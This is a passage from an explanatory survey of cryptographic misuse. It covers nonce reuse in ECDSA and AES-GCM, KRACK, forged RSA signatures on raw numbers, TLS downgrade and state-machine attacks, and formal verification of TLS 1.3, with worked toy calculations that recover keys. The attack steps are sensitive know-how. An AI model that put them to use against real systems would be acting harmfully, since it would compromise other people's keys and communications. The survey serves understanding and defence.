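An ECDSA signature, the kind made by the YubiKeys that EUCLEAK broke, consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer derives r from the secret nonce k alone, and s comes from the same equation as before:

s = k⁻¹(h + xr) mod q

where h is the hash of the message and x is the private key. If the signer uses the same k for two messages, both signatures have the same r, so anyone who compares them will notice. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the term xr and leaves s₂ − s₁ = k⁻¹(h₂ − h₁). Therefore

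k = (h₂ − h₁)/(s₂ − s₁) mod q, and x = (s₁k − h₁)/r mod q.

A toy example modulo 23 shows how little work this takes. Let r be 4 (in real ECDSA it comes from a point on an elliptic curve), let the hashes be 3 and 10, and let the corresponding values of s be 20 and 3.

1. The hashes differ by 10 − 3 = 7. The signatures differ by 3 − 20 = −17, which is 6 modulo 23.
2. So k = 7/6. Dividing by 6 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 6 × 4 = 24 leaves a remainder of 1. This gives 28, so k = 5.
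3. Then x = (20 × 5 − 3)/4 = 97/4. Modulo 23, 97 is 5, and dividing by 4 is the same as multiplying by 6. This gives 30, so the private key is 7.

The same arithmetic works with real 256-bit numbers, and the attacker never has to solve the elliptic-curve problem that ECDSA's security depends on. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had used the same k every time it signed software for the PlayStation 3. The group could therefore compute Sony's private key and sign programs that the console would accept as genuine.

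Sony's mistake was crude, but programmers who do nothing unusual can also end up reusing a nonce. In 2013 thieves stole bitcoins from several Android wallet apps because Android's faulty random-number generator sometimes produced the same nonce twice. The apps had used the generator that Android provided for the purpose.

### Nonce reuse in AES-GCM

AES-GCM needs a nonce that never repeats under the same key, though it doesn't have to be secret. The sender encrypts by XORing the message with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the nonce. If two messages use the same key and nonce, XORing their ciphertexts cancels the stream and leaves the XOR of the messages, C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂. An attacker who knows or guesses one message can then read the other, up to the length of the shorter one.

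The damage to authentication is worse. For a message of one block, with no header data, the tag is

T = C·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ S

where C is the ciphertext, L encodes its length, H is a secret number fixed by the key, and S is a mask that depends on the key and the nonce. (The multiplication takes place in a finite field of 2¹²⁸ elements.) With a repeated nonce and equal lengths, the last two terms cancel, and T₁ ⊕ T₂ = (C₁ ⊕ C₂)·H². The attacker divides and takes the square root, which is unique in this field, to get H. They can then take any other message sent under that key, work out its mask S from its tag, and attach a valid tag to an altered version. One repetition is enough to spoil every later message under the same key. Antoine Joux pointed this out in 2006, before GCM became an American standard.

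Programmers have made this mistake in practice. In 2016, Hanno Böck and several colleagues scanned the internet and found 184 HTTPS servers that repeated GCM nonces. More than 70,000 others picked nonces at random, which is safe only if the server doesn't send too many messages under one key.

### KRACK

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed in 2017 that an attacker can cause a nonce to repeat even when the programmer has followed the standard. Their attack, KRACK ("key reinstallation attack"), works on WPA2, then the usual way of securing Wi-Fi. WPA2 numbers the packets it sends and uses each packet's number in its nonce.

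1. A device joining the network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. On receiving the third, it installs the key, sets its packet counter to the starting value and sends the fourth.
2. The attacker, who relays traffic between the two, blocks the fourth message.
3. The access point gets no answer and sends the third message again.
4. The device installs the same key again and resets its counter, so its next packets reuse nonces that it has already used.

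On most networks the attacker could then decrypt packets and replay old ones. On networks using a newer mode based on GCM, they could also recover H and forge packets. The attack was even worse against some Linux and Android devices, because their software erased the key from memory after first installing it and then installed an all-zero key the second time.

Researchers proved in 2005 that the four-message handshake keeps the key secret, and it does so even during KRACK. Vanhoef and Piessens explain that this proof didn't cover when or how often a device installs the key, while the proof for the encryption assumed that nonces never repeat. Products that followed the standard by accepting a repeated third message were vulnerable. Windows and Apple's iOS resisted this version of the attack because they ignored the repeated message, which violated the standard.

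### Signing unpadded numbers with RSA

With RSA, developers skip the step of hashing the message before signing it. In the simplest version with a security proof, the signer hashes the message and raises only the hash to the secret exponent. Lecture slides from the University of Oxford give the theorem for this version, which is that nobody can forge a signature on a new message if the RSA problem is hard and the hash function behaves like a random function.

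The toy key from the blinding example, with n = 143 and public exponent 7, shows why. Without a hash, the signature on 2 is 63 and the signature on 3 is 16. Anyone can multiply these signatures to get 1,008, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 143. That 7 is a valid signature on 6, since 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 143. An attacker who can choose the numbers to be signed can build further signatures from them, and hashing removes that choice.

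Most numbers an attacker would want signed are not products of a few small ones, so forging a signature on a particular number takes much more work. *When e-th Roots Become Easier Than Factoring* (Joux, Naccache and Thomé, 2007) adapts the best-known factoring method, the number field sieve, to this task. The sieve normally searches for pairs of related numbers that both break down into small factors, which is rare. If a device will sign raw numbers, its signatures replace one number in each pair, so only the other has to break down. The time for either task grows roughly as exp(c·(ln n)^⅓·(ln ln n)^⅔), with c about 1.92 for factoring and 1.53 for forging. Joux and colleagues tested the method on a 512-bit key.

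In September 2026 a team led by Nadia Heninger at the University of California San Diego carried out the attack on a 1,024-bit key. WinFuture's *RSA-Sicherheit schwächer als gedacht* (2026) reports that the researchers sent about 4.3 billion (2³²) requests to a hardware security module that signed raw numbers. Such a module stores keys and uses them on request without revealing them. The preparation took about 1,200 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year) and the forgery about 180, spread over five months.

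Factoring the same key would take an estimated 500,000 to 1 million core-years, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026), or some 360 to 720 times as much computation as the forgery. The researchers estimate that a forgery for a 2,048-bit key would take 2⁹⁰ operations, which is still out of reach but well below the 128 bits of security that official guidance calls for. They used no graphics processors or AI tools and expect both to make forgery easier.

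Schneier (2026), in *New Attack Against RSA*, points out that the signature-forgery attack dates from 2007 and that only the implementation is new. *Breaking RSA May Not Be Equivalent to Factoring* argued in 1998 that breaking RSA with small exponents may be easier than factoring. Some coverage made the result sound more surprising than it was. TechSpot, for example, quotes Heninger as saying that cryptographers thought forging a signature required factoring first. The attack doesn't recover the private key, and it fails against signatures with the usual hashing and padding.

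For a module that signs whatever number it receives, this is a usage gap, because the theorem requires hashing and the module's users have left it out. Blind signatures are a harder case because the signer must sign a number without learning what it stands for, so it can't do the hashing itself. Privacy Pass, which Apple and Cloudflare use to let people prove they are legitimate visitors without identifying themselves, has a version that works this way. *The One-More-RSA-Inversion Problems and the Security of Chaum's Blind Signature Scheme* (Bellare, Namprempre and colleagues, 2003) describes a proof for such signatures, which assumes that an attacker who has obtained some number of raw signatures can't produce one more. The 2007 method attacks that assumption and shows that it is easier to break than the difficulty of factoring would suggest. In practice, as WinFuture notes, an attacker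 would need an enormous number of requests, and many services change their keys regularly.

Leaving out the padding is much more dangerous when checking signatures. Vulners' *ENS DNSSEC Oracle Vulnerable to RSA Signature Forgery* describes a 2026 flaw in the Ethereum Name Service, a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain. Its code compared only the last 20 or 32 bytes of the decrypted signature with the expected hash and ignored the rest. Suppose the public exponent is 3 and the check covers only the last two decimal digits, which should be 77. The attacker then needs a number whose cube ends in 77, such as 53 (53³ = 148,877). The attacker can find one with almost no computing, without making any requests or knowing the secret key.

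### How often do developers get it wrong?

In 2014, David Lazar and colleagues examined 269 vulnerabilities filed under "cryptographic issues" in the public CVE database between January 2011 and May 2014. They found that 17% were bugs in cryptographic libraries and 83% were mistakes in applications that used those libraries. These percentages don't measure harm, since one library bug can affect thousands of applications. The category also leaves out most memory errors, including Heartbleed, so the true share for libraries was probably higher than 17%.

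In 2013, Manuel Egele and colleagues ran an automatic checker on 11,748 Android apps that used Java's cryptographic functions and found that 88% broke at least one of six basic rules. The most common violation was using ECB, a mode that always encrypts equal blocks to equal ciphertext. In 48% of the apps, the programmer had requested "AES" without naming a mode, and the library defaulted to ECB. In 31%, including some of the same apps, the code contained an encryption key that anyone who downloaded the app could find. The check couldn't show whether the encrypted data mattered, so fewer than 88% would have been worth attacking.

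The best evidence on interfaces comes from a 2017 experiment in which Yasemin Acar and colleagues recruited 256 Python programmers through GitHub and assigned each of them one of five cryptographic libraries for a few short tasks. Libraries designed to be simple led to more secure code. Good documentation with examples compensated for a complicated interface in getting programs to work, but not in making them secure. Simple libraries didn't help much when they lacked a feature the task needed, such as a way to store a key. In about a fifth of the solutions that worked, the programmer believed the code was secure when it wasn't.

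Error rates in AI-written code depend heavily on the task. In 2025, the security company Veracode gave 80 programming tasks to more than 100 language models and found security flaws in 45% of the answers. When the risk was choosing a weak cryptographic algorithm, the models failed only about 14% of the time. In 2024, Zahra Mousavi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 48 harder tasks, which required using Java's security interfaces correctly from start to finish. About 70% of the programs misused an interface, and for roughly half of the tasks every attempt did. Choosing AES over an obsolete cipher is easier than handling AES nonces, keys and modes correctly. Much better models have since replaced those in both studies, so the rates are out of date, but the difference between the two kinds of task may well persist.

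### Careless developers or bad interfaces?

Developers misuse sound primitives partly because they don't know or care enough about security. For example, some write secret keys into source code, though no library requires it. In 2017, Alena Naiakshina and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to program the registration part of a website, and told half of them to store the passwords securely. None of the other half did so. Some of them knew how, but they hadn't been asked for security.

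Still, the errors follow the defaults, which carelessness doesn't explain. Nearly half of the apps Egele studied used ECB because a library chose it by default, and a better default would have fixed those apps without anyone becoming more careful. Acar's team assigned libraries to developers at random, so differences in diligence can't account for the differences in results between libraries. In a related study of 307 GitHub users, the same group found that more experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but found no significant effect of a security background.

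Libraries still ship unsafe defaults. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes how PyJWT, a Python library for signed web tokens, by default prints a warning and goes on verifying when a signing key is too short. A key in one particular format could even be empty, which would let anyone compute a valid signature. A programmer who reads the warnings would catch this, but the library could have rejected the key instead.

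Bad interfaces therefore seem to explain more of the errors that a library could have prevented. What developers know and are told to do matters more when they hard-code keys or forget to protect data. KRACK fits neither explanation, because the flaw was in the standard itself, which programmers had implemented carefully.

### Designs that tolerate mistakes

Programmers sometimes repeat a nonce, but cryptographers can design encryption that survives this mistake. Rogaway and Thomas Shrimpton formally defined such misuse resistance in 2006, and the best-known example is AES-GCM-SIV, which became an internet specification in 2019. The sender first computes the tag from the nonce, the header and the whole message, then uses the tag to start the stream of bits that encrypts the message. Different messages get different tags, except by an extremely unlikely coincidence, so they get different streams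 even under the same nonce. The ciphertexts match only if the nonce, header and message are all the same, in which case the attacker learns that someone sent the same thing twice.

This protection requires the sender to read the entire message before encrypting the first byte, which is awkward for large files and live streams. Security still declines gradually if the same nonce repeats very often.

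The remedy for signatures is to compute the nonce instead of choosing it at random. The newer signature scheme Ed25519 and a 2013 specification for ECDSA both use a hash function to derive the nonce from the private key and the message. Different messages therefore get different nonces, and signing the same message again produces the same signature, which reveals nothing new. This prevents Sony's mistake, and it also prevents the Android wallets' failure as long as the wallet has a good key.

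The nonce must still be unpredictable over its full range. PuTTY, a popular SSH program for Windows, computed nonces by its own method, which predated the 2013 specification. For one type of key, q has 521 bits, but PuTTY derived the nonce from a 512-bit hash, so the nonce's first nine bits were always zero. In 2024 Bäumer and Brinkmann showed that an attacker could recover the private key from about 60 signatures.

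Deterministic nonces also help an attacker who can induce faults. The attacker has the device sign one message twice and disturbs the hash h in the second run, after the device has computed k. The two signatures then share a nonce but have different hashes, as in the toy example. If the attacker can work out the faulty hash, the same two formulas give the private key. Mixing some fresh randomness into the computation of k prevents this, and the signature stays safe even if the random-number generator fails.

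Libraries with safe defaults, such as NaCl and Google's Tink, go further by offering a function that encrypts and authenticates a message, so the programmer doesn't have to pick a mode. NaCl's nonces are 192 bits long, so a program can choose them at random with practically no risk of a repeat. A signing function that always hashes and pads its input would have stopped the raw RSA attack on the hardware module.

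But developers who need something the interface doesn't offer may build their own workaround. Intel required programs for its SGX security feature to carry RSA signatures with a particular public exponent. *RSA Signatures Under Hardware Restrictions* (Joye and Michalevsky, 2018) reported that some commercial security modules didn't support that exponent, and proposed a workaround. *On the Dangers of RSA Exponent Transforms* (Lau, Shea and Heninger, 2025) later analysed the security of this workaround, among other constructions.

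Whatever library they use, programmers must decide which data needs protecting and who should have the key, store the key where an attacker can't read it, and detect when someone resends an old, valid message. AES-GCM-SIV accepts a hard-coded key just as ECB does, and anyone who extracts that key from the app can decrypt everything encrypted with it.

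## How was TLS forced into weak or skipped steps, and did TLS 1.3 end it?

For years, many server operators left obsolete encryption switched on in TLS so that old clients could still connect. This allowed downgrade attacks, in which someone on the network makes a modern browser and server settle on a weaker option than the best one they share. The practice had seemed harmless because the two would normally choose that best option. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers published four attacks that exploited obsolete encryption, and a related study found clients that accepted handshakes with essential steps missing. The designers of TLS 1.3 responded by removing most of the options and having cryptographers analyse the drafts.

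### The TLS 1.2 handshake

A cipher suite is a named combination of algorithms for agreeing on a key, encrypting data and detecting changes. In TLS 1.2, a handshake with a Diffie-Hellman suite runs like this:

1. The client sends a random number and a list of the cipher suites it supports.
2. The server replies with its own random number and the suite it has chosen.
3. The server sends its certificate, a prime p, a base g and the value gᵇ mod p, where b is secret. It signs p, g and gᵇ together with the two random numbers.
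4. The client checks the signature and sends gᵃ mod p, where a is its own secret. Both sides can now compute gᵃᵇ mod p, from which they derive the session keys.
5. Each side sends a "Finished" message with a tag, computed from the new keys, over all the handshake messages it has seen.

For example, let p be 23 and g be 5. A server with b = 15 sends 19, and a client with a = 6 sends 8. The server computes 8¹⁵ and the client computes 19⁶, and both get 2 modulo 23. An eavesdropper sees 19 and 8 but would have to find one of the exponents, which is the discrete logarithm problem.

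If an attacker changes the list in step 1, the two sides have seen different messages and their Finished tags won't match. But the keys for those tags come from the key exchange chosen in step 2, so an attacker who can force a weak exchange and break it in time can compute the keys and forge matching tags.

### Logjam

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong cryptography, so early versions of TLS included "export" suites whose Diffie-Hellman primes had at most 512 bits. Browsers later stopped offering these suites, but many servers still accepted them. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe the Logjam attack, which they first published in 2015:

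1. The client offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman among other suites. The attacker replaces the list with a single entry, export Diffie-Hellman.
2. The server chooses the export suite. The attacker changes the name in the reply to ordinary Diffie-Hellman.
3. The server sends a 512-bit prime, g and gᵇ with its signature. The attacker passes this message on unchanged.
4. The client accepts the signature and sends gᵃ and its Finished message. The attacker computes b from gᵇ, and from that the session keys.
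5. The attacker sends the client a forged Finished message that matches what the client saw. From then on the client is talking to the attacker.

The signature in step 3 is genuine. It covers the two random numbers as well as p, g and gᵇ, but not the name of the cipher suite, and the message has the same format in both suites. The client could have noticed only that the prime was short, but browsers at the time accepted 512-bit primes.

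The attacker still has to find b while the client waits. Most of the computation in the best method, the number field sieve, depends only on the prime, so the attacker can do it before seeing any server's value. In the toy example, an attacker who expects p = 23 and g = 5 works out in advance that, modulo 23, 5² is 2 and 5¹⁶ is 3. When a server sends 19, the attacker multiplies it by 5 and gets 95, which is 3 modulo 23. Since 19 × 5 is therefore equal to 5¹⁶, 19 is equal to 5¹⁵, and b is 15. The same small table helps with every other value that any server sends with this prime.

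This was worthwhile because many servers used the same primes. Of the vulnerable sites, 82% used a single 512-bit prime that came with the Apache web server, and another 10% used a second prime. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on the precomputation for each, using about ten core-years of processor time. After that, finding an individual b took a median of 70 seconds. Most browsers give up sooner, but the researchers could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending warning messages that reset its timer. Some servers also reused the same b, for two hours in the case of Microsoft's software, so an attacker could compute it before the victim connected.

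In March 2015, 8.4% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains accepted the export suite. Browser makers responded by refusing short primes.

The precomputation also threatens 1,024-bit primes, even without a downgrade. Adrian and colleagues estimate that hardware costing roughly $13 million could do the precomputation for one such prime a year, though they warn that their estimates for primes of this size are crude. Precomputing for the most common primes would have let an eavesdropper read connections to 18% of popular HTTPS sites and 66% of a common type of virtual private network. They argue that leaked documents about how the US National Security Agency decrypts such networks are consistent with this method. They acknowledge that the evidence is circumstantial, since the agency could have obtained the keys in another way.

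### FREAK, POODLE and DROWN

FREAK also used export cryptography, but it needed a bug in the client. In an export RSA handshake, the server sends a temporary 512-bit RSA key, signed with its long-term key. An ordinary RSA handshake contains no such message, yet OpenSSL and the TLS libraries of Apple and Microsoft accepted one and used the weak key. An attacker could request the export suite from the server and pass the signed weak key to a client that had asked for ordinary RSA. Factoring the key cost around $100 and took hours, but many servers kept the same key for days.

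When researchers announced FREAK on 3 March 2015, 36.7% of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export RSA, according to daily scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015). A week later the figure was 6.5%, and *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put it at 1.8% the following March. Among the million most popular domains, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5% in that first week. Only clients with the FREAK bug were at risk. They accounted for about 18% of 1.2 million page loads on a site for testing browsers, whose visitors are hardly typical.

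POODLE exploited browser behavior outside the TLS handshake. If a connection failed, many browsers tried again with an older version of the protocol, in case the server didn't support the newer one. An attacker could block each attempt until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, which dates from 1996. The Finished messages offered no protection, because the browser requested SSL 3.0 in the last attempt and both sides saw the same messages.

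In SSL 3.0, the integrity tag doesn't cover the padding, and the receiver checks only the padding's last byte. Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014) used this as a padding oracle in *This POODLE Bites*. The attacker runs a script in the victim's browser that sends requests whose last block is all padding, then replaces that block with a copy of the encrypted block containing an unknown byte of a login cookie. The server accepts the altered request about once in 256 attempts, and each success reveals a byte.

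Censys' *The POODLE Attack and Tracking SSLv3 Deployment* reports that 96.9% of popular HTTPS sites supported SSL 3.0 at the time. In a separate survey of 200,000 sites, reported in PKI Consortium's *Working Groups* (2014), support fell from 98% to 61% within a month. For servers that had to keep SSL 3.0, Möller and colleagues recommended a signal that browsers add whenever they retry with an older version. A server that receives the signal refuses the connection if it supports a newer version.

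Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, recorded modern TLS connections that used RSA key transport, then decrypted one of them with the help of a server that had the same RSA key and still accepted SSL 2.0. The attack worked even if the client had never supported SSL 2.0. In its export mode, SSL 2.0 uses keys with only 40 secret bits, so an attacker can try every possible key. The attack also exploited a defence against Bleichenbacher's attack, in which servers substitute a random secret when a ciphertext is malformed. An attacker could use this defence as an oracle by submitting the same ciphertext twice and recovering the key each time. If the two keys differed, the ciphertext was malformed.

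To decrypt one connection, the attacker had to record about 1,000, make 40,000 connections to the old server and do 2⁵⁰ steps of computation. The computation took under eight hours and cost $440 on rented machines. A bug in older versions of OpenSSL reduced this to a minute on one processor. Only 17% of HTTPS servers supported SSL 2.0 themselves, but 33% were vulnerable because many shared a key with another machine, such as a mail server, that supported it.

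### Clients that skipped steps

A systematic search turned up the bug behind FREAK. The TLS standards prescribe a sequence of messages for each kind of handshake, but leave programmers to combine these sequences into one state machine, a program that tracks which message may come next. Suppose one handshake requires message A and then B, and another requires C and then D. A programmer who reuses code may write a client that accepts A or C, followed by B or D. This client also accepts A followed by D, a sequence that nobody designed or analysed. If C carries the server's signature, the client skips authentication when it accepts A in place of C.

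Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, looked for such errors in a study they first published in 2015 and nicknamed SMACK. They started from the valid sequences and generated invalid ones by three rules:

- *Skip* leaves out a required message.
- *Hop* begins one kind of handshake and continues with a message from another.
- *Repeat* sends an earlier message again where it doesn't belong.

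Each test sequence ended at its first invalid message, which a correct program should reject. When a program carried on instead, the researchers read its code to see whether an attacker could exploit the mistake. They preferred these sequences to random ones, which also revealed errors but took longer to interpret.

Six of the eight libraries tested had serious flaws, which the researchers used to build ten practical attacks. GnuTLS's client accepted none of 83 invalid sequences, and OpenSSL's accepted three. Java's server accepted 46 of 94, and the client in Mono, a platform for running .NET programs, accepted 32 of 35.

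The worst flaw affected clients written in Java. An attacker could send such a client PayPal's certificate, which is public, then leave out both the signed key exchange and the message that turns on encryption, and skip to the Finished message. Without a key exchange, the client checked the Finished tag using an empty secret, so the attacker could compute a valid tag. The client then treated unencrypted data from the attacker as data from PayPal. In CyaSSL, the library now called wolfSSL, a tag of 12 zero bytes had the same effect.

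Beurdouche and colleagues also wrote a new state machine for OpenSSL and used a verification tool to prove that it followed their specification. Partly because of this work, OpenSSL's developers rewrote their own state machine from scratch for version 1.1.0.

### Why proofs of single suites didn't help

By 2015 cryptographers had proofs for most of TLS 1.2's cipher suites. In *Provable security of Internet cryptography protocols*, Stebila (2018) explains one reason the proofs took so long. The usual security definition for key exchange is a game in which the attacker receives either the real session key or a random string and must tell which it is. TLS 1.2 encrypts its Finished message with the session key, so the attacker can find out by trying the string on that message. The handshake therefore fails the definition, although this does no harm in practice. Early proofs dealt with shortened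 versions of the handshake. In 2012 Tibor Jager and colleagues avoided the problem by defining security for the handshake and the encrypted channel together, and proved that the full signed Diffie-Hellman suite meets the new definition.

Logjam broke connections that the client treated as using this kind of suite. The theorem still holds because it covers servers that run one suite in isolation, where every set of Diffie-Hellman values the server signs is strong. A real server used the same key to sign 512-bit values for its export suite, and the attacker moved one of those signatures into the other handshake without forging anything. This is a model gap. In 1996, David Wagner and Bruce Schneier had already described an attack that mixed two suites.

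Beurdouche and colleagues list three more conditions to prove when extending a proof from one suite to a server that supports many. The suite's message sequence must be impossible to confuse with another's, the suites must be able to share a long-term signing key safely, and each suite's session keys must be independent of the others'. FREAK exploited client code that failed the first condition, and Logjam showed that TLS 1.2 itself fails the second.

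Even a proof that covers negotiation may give only a limited guarantee. Benjamin Dowling and Stebila proved in 2015 that TLS with the retry habit and the signal recommended after POODLE authenticates as securely as the weakest version that both sides still support, which is a weak guarantee if that version is SSL 3.0.

### Designing TLS 1.3 alongside its proofs

Work on TLS 1.3 began in 2014, and the standard appeared in August 2018. Its designers removed RSA key transport, CBC encryption, export suites, the RC4 cipher, compression, renegotiation within a connection and Diffie-Hellman primes chosen by the server. The original standard defines only five cipher suites, and choosing among them doesn't change the order of the messages. TLS 1.3 also uses different keys for the handshake and for the data that follows, which removes the obstacle that held up proofs for TLS 1.2.

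The server now signs a hash of the entire handshake up to that point, including the client's original list of suites and the server's choice. If an attacker alters either, the client computes a different hash and rejects the signature. Logjam fails at step 3, before anyone has to rely on the new keys.

A server may use the same signing key for TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3, so the designers also had to stop attackers from reusing a signature from one version in the other. In TLS 1.3, the signed data begins with 64 space characters and a fixed label. In TLS 1.2, it begins with 32 random bytes from the client, which an attacker could set to spaces, and then normally 32 from the server, which the attacker can't choose. A signature made for one version therefore won't pass for the other.

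The new signature doesn't help if an attacker persuades both sides to use TLS 1.2. To reveal this, a server that supports TLS 1.3 but agrees to use TLS 1.2 ends its random number with a downgrade marker, the letters DOWNGRD followed by the byte 01. A client that offered TLS 1.3 and sees the marker knows that someone has interfered, and disconnects. The attacker can't erase the marker because the old signature covers the random numbers, even though it doesn't cover the suite.

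That works only if the server signs something, which it doesn't do in TLS 1.2's RSA key transport. In 2018 Eyal Ronen and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this by downgrading a connection to RSA key transport and decrypting the secret with a padding oracle. By querying five servers with the same key in parallel, the attacker could finish in under 30 seconds, before most browsers timed out. The attacker also had to run a program on the servers' machines to observe their caches.

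Researchers analysed drafts of TLS 1.3 in two main ways. In the symbolic approach, a tool treats encryption and signatures as perfect and searches for ways to combine messages from any number of connections into an attack. In the computational approach, researchers prove by reduction that any efficient attack on the protocol could be used to break one of the cryptographic assumptions it relies on.

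Cas Cremers and colleagues used the symbolic tool Tamarin. In 2016 they modelled draft 10, together with a proposal for letting a server ask for the client's certificate later in a connection, and found an attack on the combination:

1. Alice, who has a client certificate, connects to a malicious server run by Charlie. Charlie separately connects to Bob's server. Each connection leaves the two sides with a key for resuming it later.
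2. Alice resumes her connection. Charlie resumes his with Bob and copies random numbers and key names from one to the other, so that the handshake messages are identical although the keys differ.
3. Bob asks for a certificate, and Charlie passes the request to Alice.
4. Alice signs her handshake messages. Because they are the same as Bob's, Charlie can forward the signature, and Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

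The working group confirmed the problem. In the final standard, the client's signature also covers the server's Finished message, which depends on the key. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues proposed the downgrade marker after finding, in similar work, that early drafts did not stop an attacker from forcing a connection down to TLS 1.2.

In 2017 the Tamarin team analysed draft 21 of TLS 1.3, with its different kinds of handshake running side by side. They proved most of the standard's intended security properties, including that session keys stay secret and that later theft of a long-term key doesn't expose earlier connections. They also found that a client that authenticates after the handshake can't tell whether the server has accepted its certificate, which could mislead some applications.

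The same year, Bhargavan, Bruno Blanchet and Nadim Kobeissi analysed draft 18 with two tools. In ProVerif, a symbolic tool, they modelled weak algorithms and TLS 1.3 running alongside TLS 1.2, and checked that attacks such as Logjam no longer worked against TLS 1.3. With CryptoVerif, they produced a machine-checked computational proof of the new protocol. These results are much stronger than any available when earlier versions of TLS appeared, and they arrived in time to change the design.

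### Selfie

TLS 1.3 lets two machines authenticate each other with a secret key they already share, called a pre-shared key, instead of certificates. Some of these keys come from an earlier connection, and an administrator may install others by hand. In 2019, eight months after the standard appeared, Drucker and Gueron announced an attack on the hand-installed keys in *Selfie*.

Suppose machines A and B share a key, and each can act as either client or server. A opens a connection to B, but the attacker intercepts A's first message and sends it back to A's own server program. The server has the right key, so the handshake succeeds and A's client accepts the connection as one to B. The attacker doesn't learn the key and can't read the data, but A has misidentified the machine at the other end, which the protocol was supposed to prevent. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated this with OpenSSL.

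The same thing can happen in larger groups that share a key. *Guidance for External PSK Usage in TLS* (Housley, 2020) describes an attacker who redirects messages A meant for B to a third machine, C, that has the same key. If C supports weaker cipher suites than B, this is also a downgrade attack.

In *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), Kobeissi explains how the analysis he worked on missed the Selfie attack. The CryptoVerif model assumed that exactly one client and one server held each key, which ruled out the attack. The ProVerif model allowed the attack but counted authentication as correct if the other side was any legitimate holder of the key, including the client itself. *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer* says the proofs ignored keys installed by hand, which is true in effect but doesn't distinguish between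 these two mistakes.

Kobeissi thinks Selfie is a poor measure of the value of the verification work, which concentrated on far more damaging attacks. A client that unknowingly talks to itself would almost certainly receive data it can't interpret, and the connection would fail. This argument is convincing for web browsers, which don't act as servers, but less so for the networks Drucker and Gueron have in mind, where every machine is both client and server and may well be able to carry out a request meant for its neighbour.

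Kobeissi also says that published proofs always state clearly which cases they cover. But by his own account the CryptoVerif model included a protection against Selfie "inadvertently", and the standard never told administrators to provide it. *Importing External Pre-Shared Keys (PSKs) for TLS 1.3* (Benjamin and Wood, 2022) calls the rule of one client and one server an "implicit assumption" and Selfie a misuse of the interface. Administrators could hardly have followed an implicit rule, so Selfie is more like Terrapin than like an ordinary usage gap. Benjamin and Wood's remedy is to derive a new key from the shared one and, if the application needs it, from the identities of the client and the server. When the identities are included, a message redirected to the wrong machine leads to a different key, and the handshake fails.

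The proofs for TLS 1.3's pre-shared key modes also needed other repairs. In 2022 Davis, Diemert and colleagues gave the first tight proofs for these modes, meaning that the guarantee doesn't weaken much as the number of connections grows. Earlier tight proofs for TLS 1.3 had treated steps of the key derivation as independent random functions, although those steps all use the same hash function. No known attack exploits this gap.

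### Skipped steps in TLS 1.3 libraries

TLS 1.3 is simpler and leaves programmers fewer message sequences to get wrong, but some still make mistakes. In 2020, researchers at the security firm NCC Group found that wolfSSL's TLS 1.3 client would accept a Finished message before the server had sent a certificate or a signature. Anyone on the network could exchange keys with the client, skip those two messages and impersonate any server, much as in the 2015 attack on Java. Two years later, wolfSSL fixed a bug in its server that let clients skip the signature proving that they owned a certificate.

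wolfSSL's TLS 1.3 code still had bugs after its developers had had years to test it. In November 2025 they fixed a client that asked to combine a pre-shared key with a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange but carried on if the server left the exchange out. Such a connection loses forward secrecy, so someone who later steals the pre-shared key can decrypt it. In 2026 they fixed a client that derived predictable keys if the server asked it to restart the handshake and then omitted the server's Diffie-Hellman value. The client still authenticated the server, which limits how an attacker in the middle could exploit this second bug.

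Four bugs in one library are better evidence about that library than about TLS 1.3. But other libraries have had serious flaws of different kinds. From 2018 to 2020, GnuTLS servers encrypted the data for resuming a connection with an all-zero key until the first key change, which let attackers impersonate the server in TLS 1.3. All five bugs were implementation gaps.

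## What leaked from post-quantum implementations during standardization?

A large quantum computer could break RSA and the Diffie-Hellman exchange that TLS 1.3 relies on, so in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition for replacements. In 2022 it chose Kyber for agreeing on keys and Dilithium as one of three signature schemes, and in August 2024 it published the standardized versions as ML-KEM and ML-DSA. As with TLS 1.3, outsiders studied the designs before they became final. They also found that Kyber's official code, which many libraries had copied, leaked private keys through variations in its running time.

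### Decrypt, re-encrypt, compare

An ML-KEM private key is a list of small numbers. The smallest version, ML-KEM-512, has 512 of them, each between −3 and 3. The public key is a set of equations in these numbers, each off by a small random error, and experts believe such equations are hard to solve. All arithmetic is modulo 3,329. To encrypt a 256-bit message, the sender changes each 1 to 1,665, leaves each 0 unchanged, and hides the results using the public key. Decryption gives 256 numbers close to 0 or 1,665, and the receiver rounds each to the nearer one.

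On its own, this scheme isn't safe against someone who can submit ciphertexts. An attacker can craft a ciphertext so that one message bit comes out as 0 or 1 depending on a single number in the private key. If they can find out which, a few thousand ciphertexts give away the whole key. ML-KEM prevents this with a variant of a method that Eiichiro Fujisaki and Tatsuaki Okamoto published in 1999:

1. The sender picks a random message and hashes it. The hash determines every random choice in the encryption, so each message has only one valid ciphertext under a given public key.
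2. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext, hashes the resulting message and encrypts it again in the same way.
3. The receiver compares the new ciphertext with the one that arrived. If they match, both sides share a key derived from the message. If not, the receiver computes a fake key from the ciphertext and a separate secret, and the attacker can't tell it from a real one.

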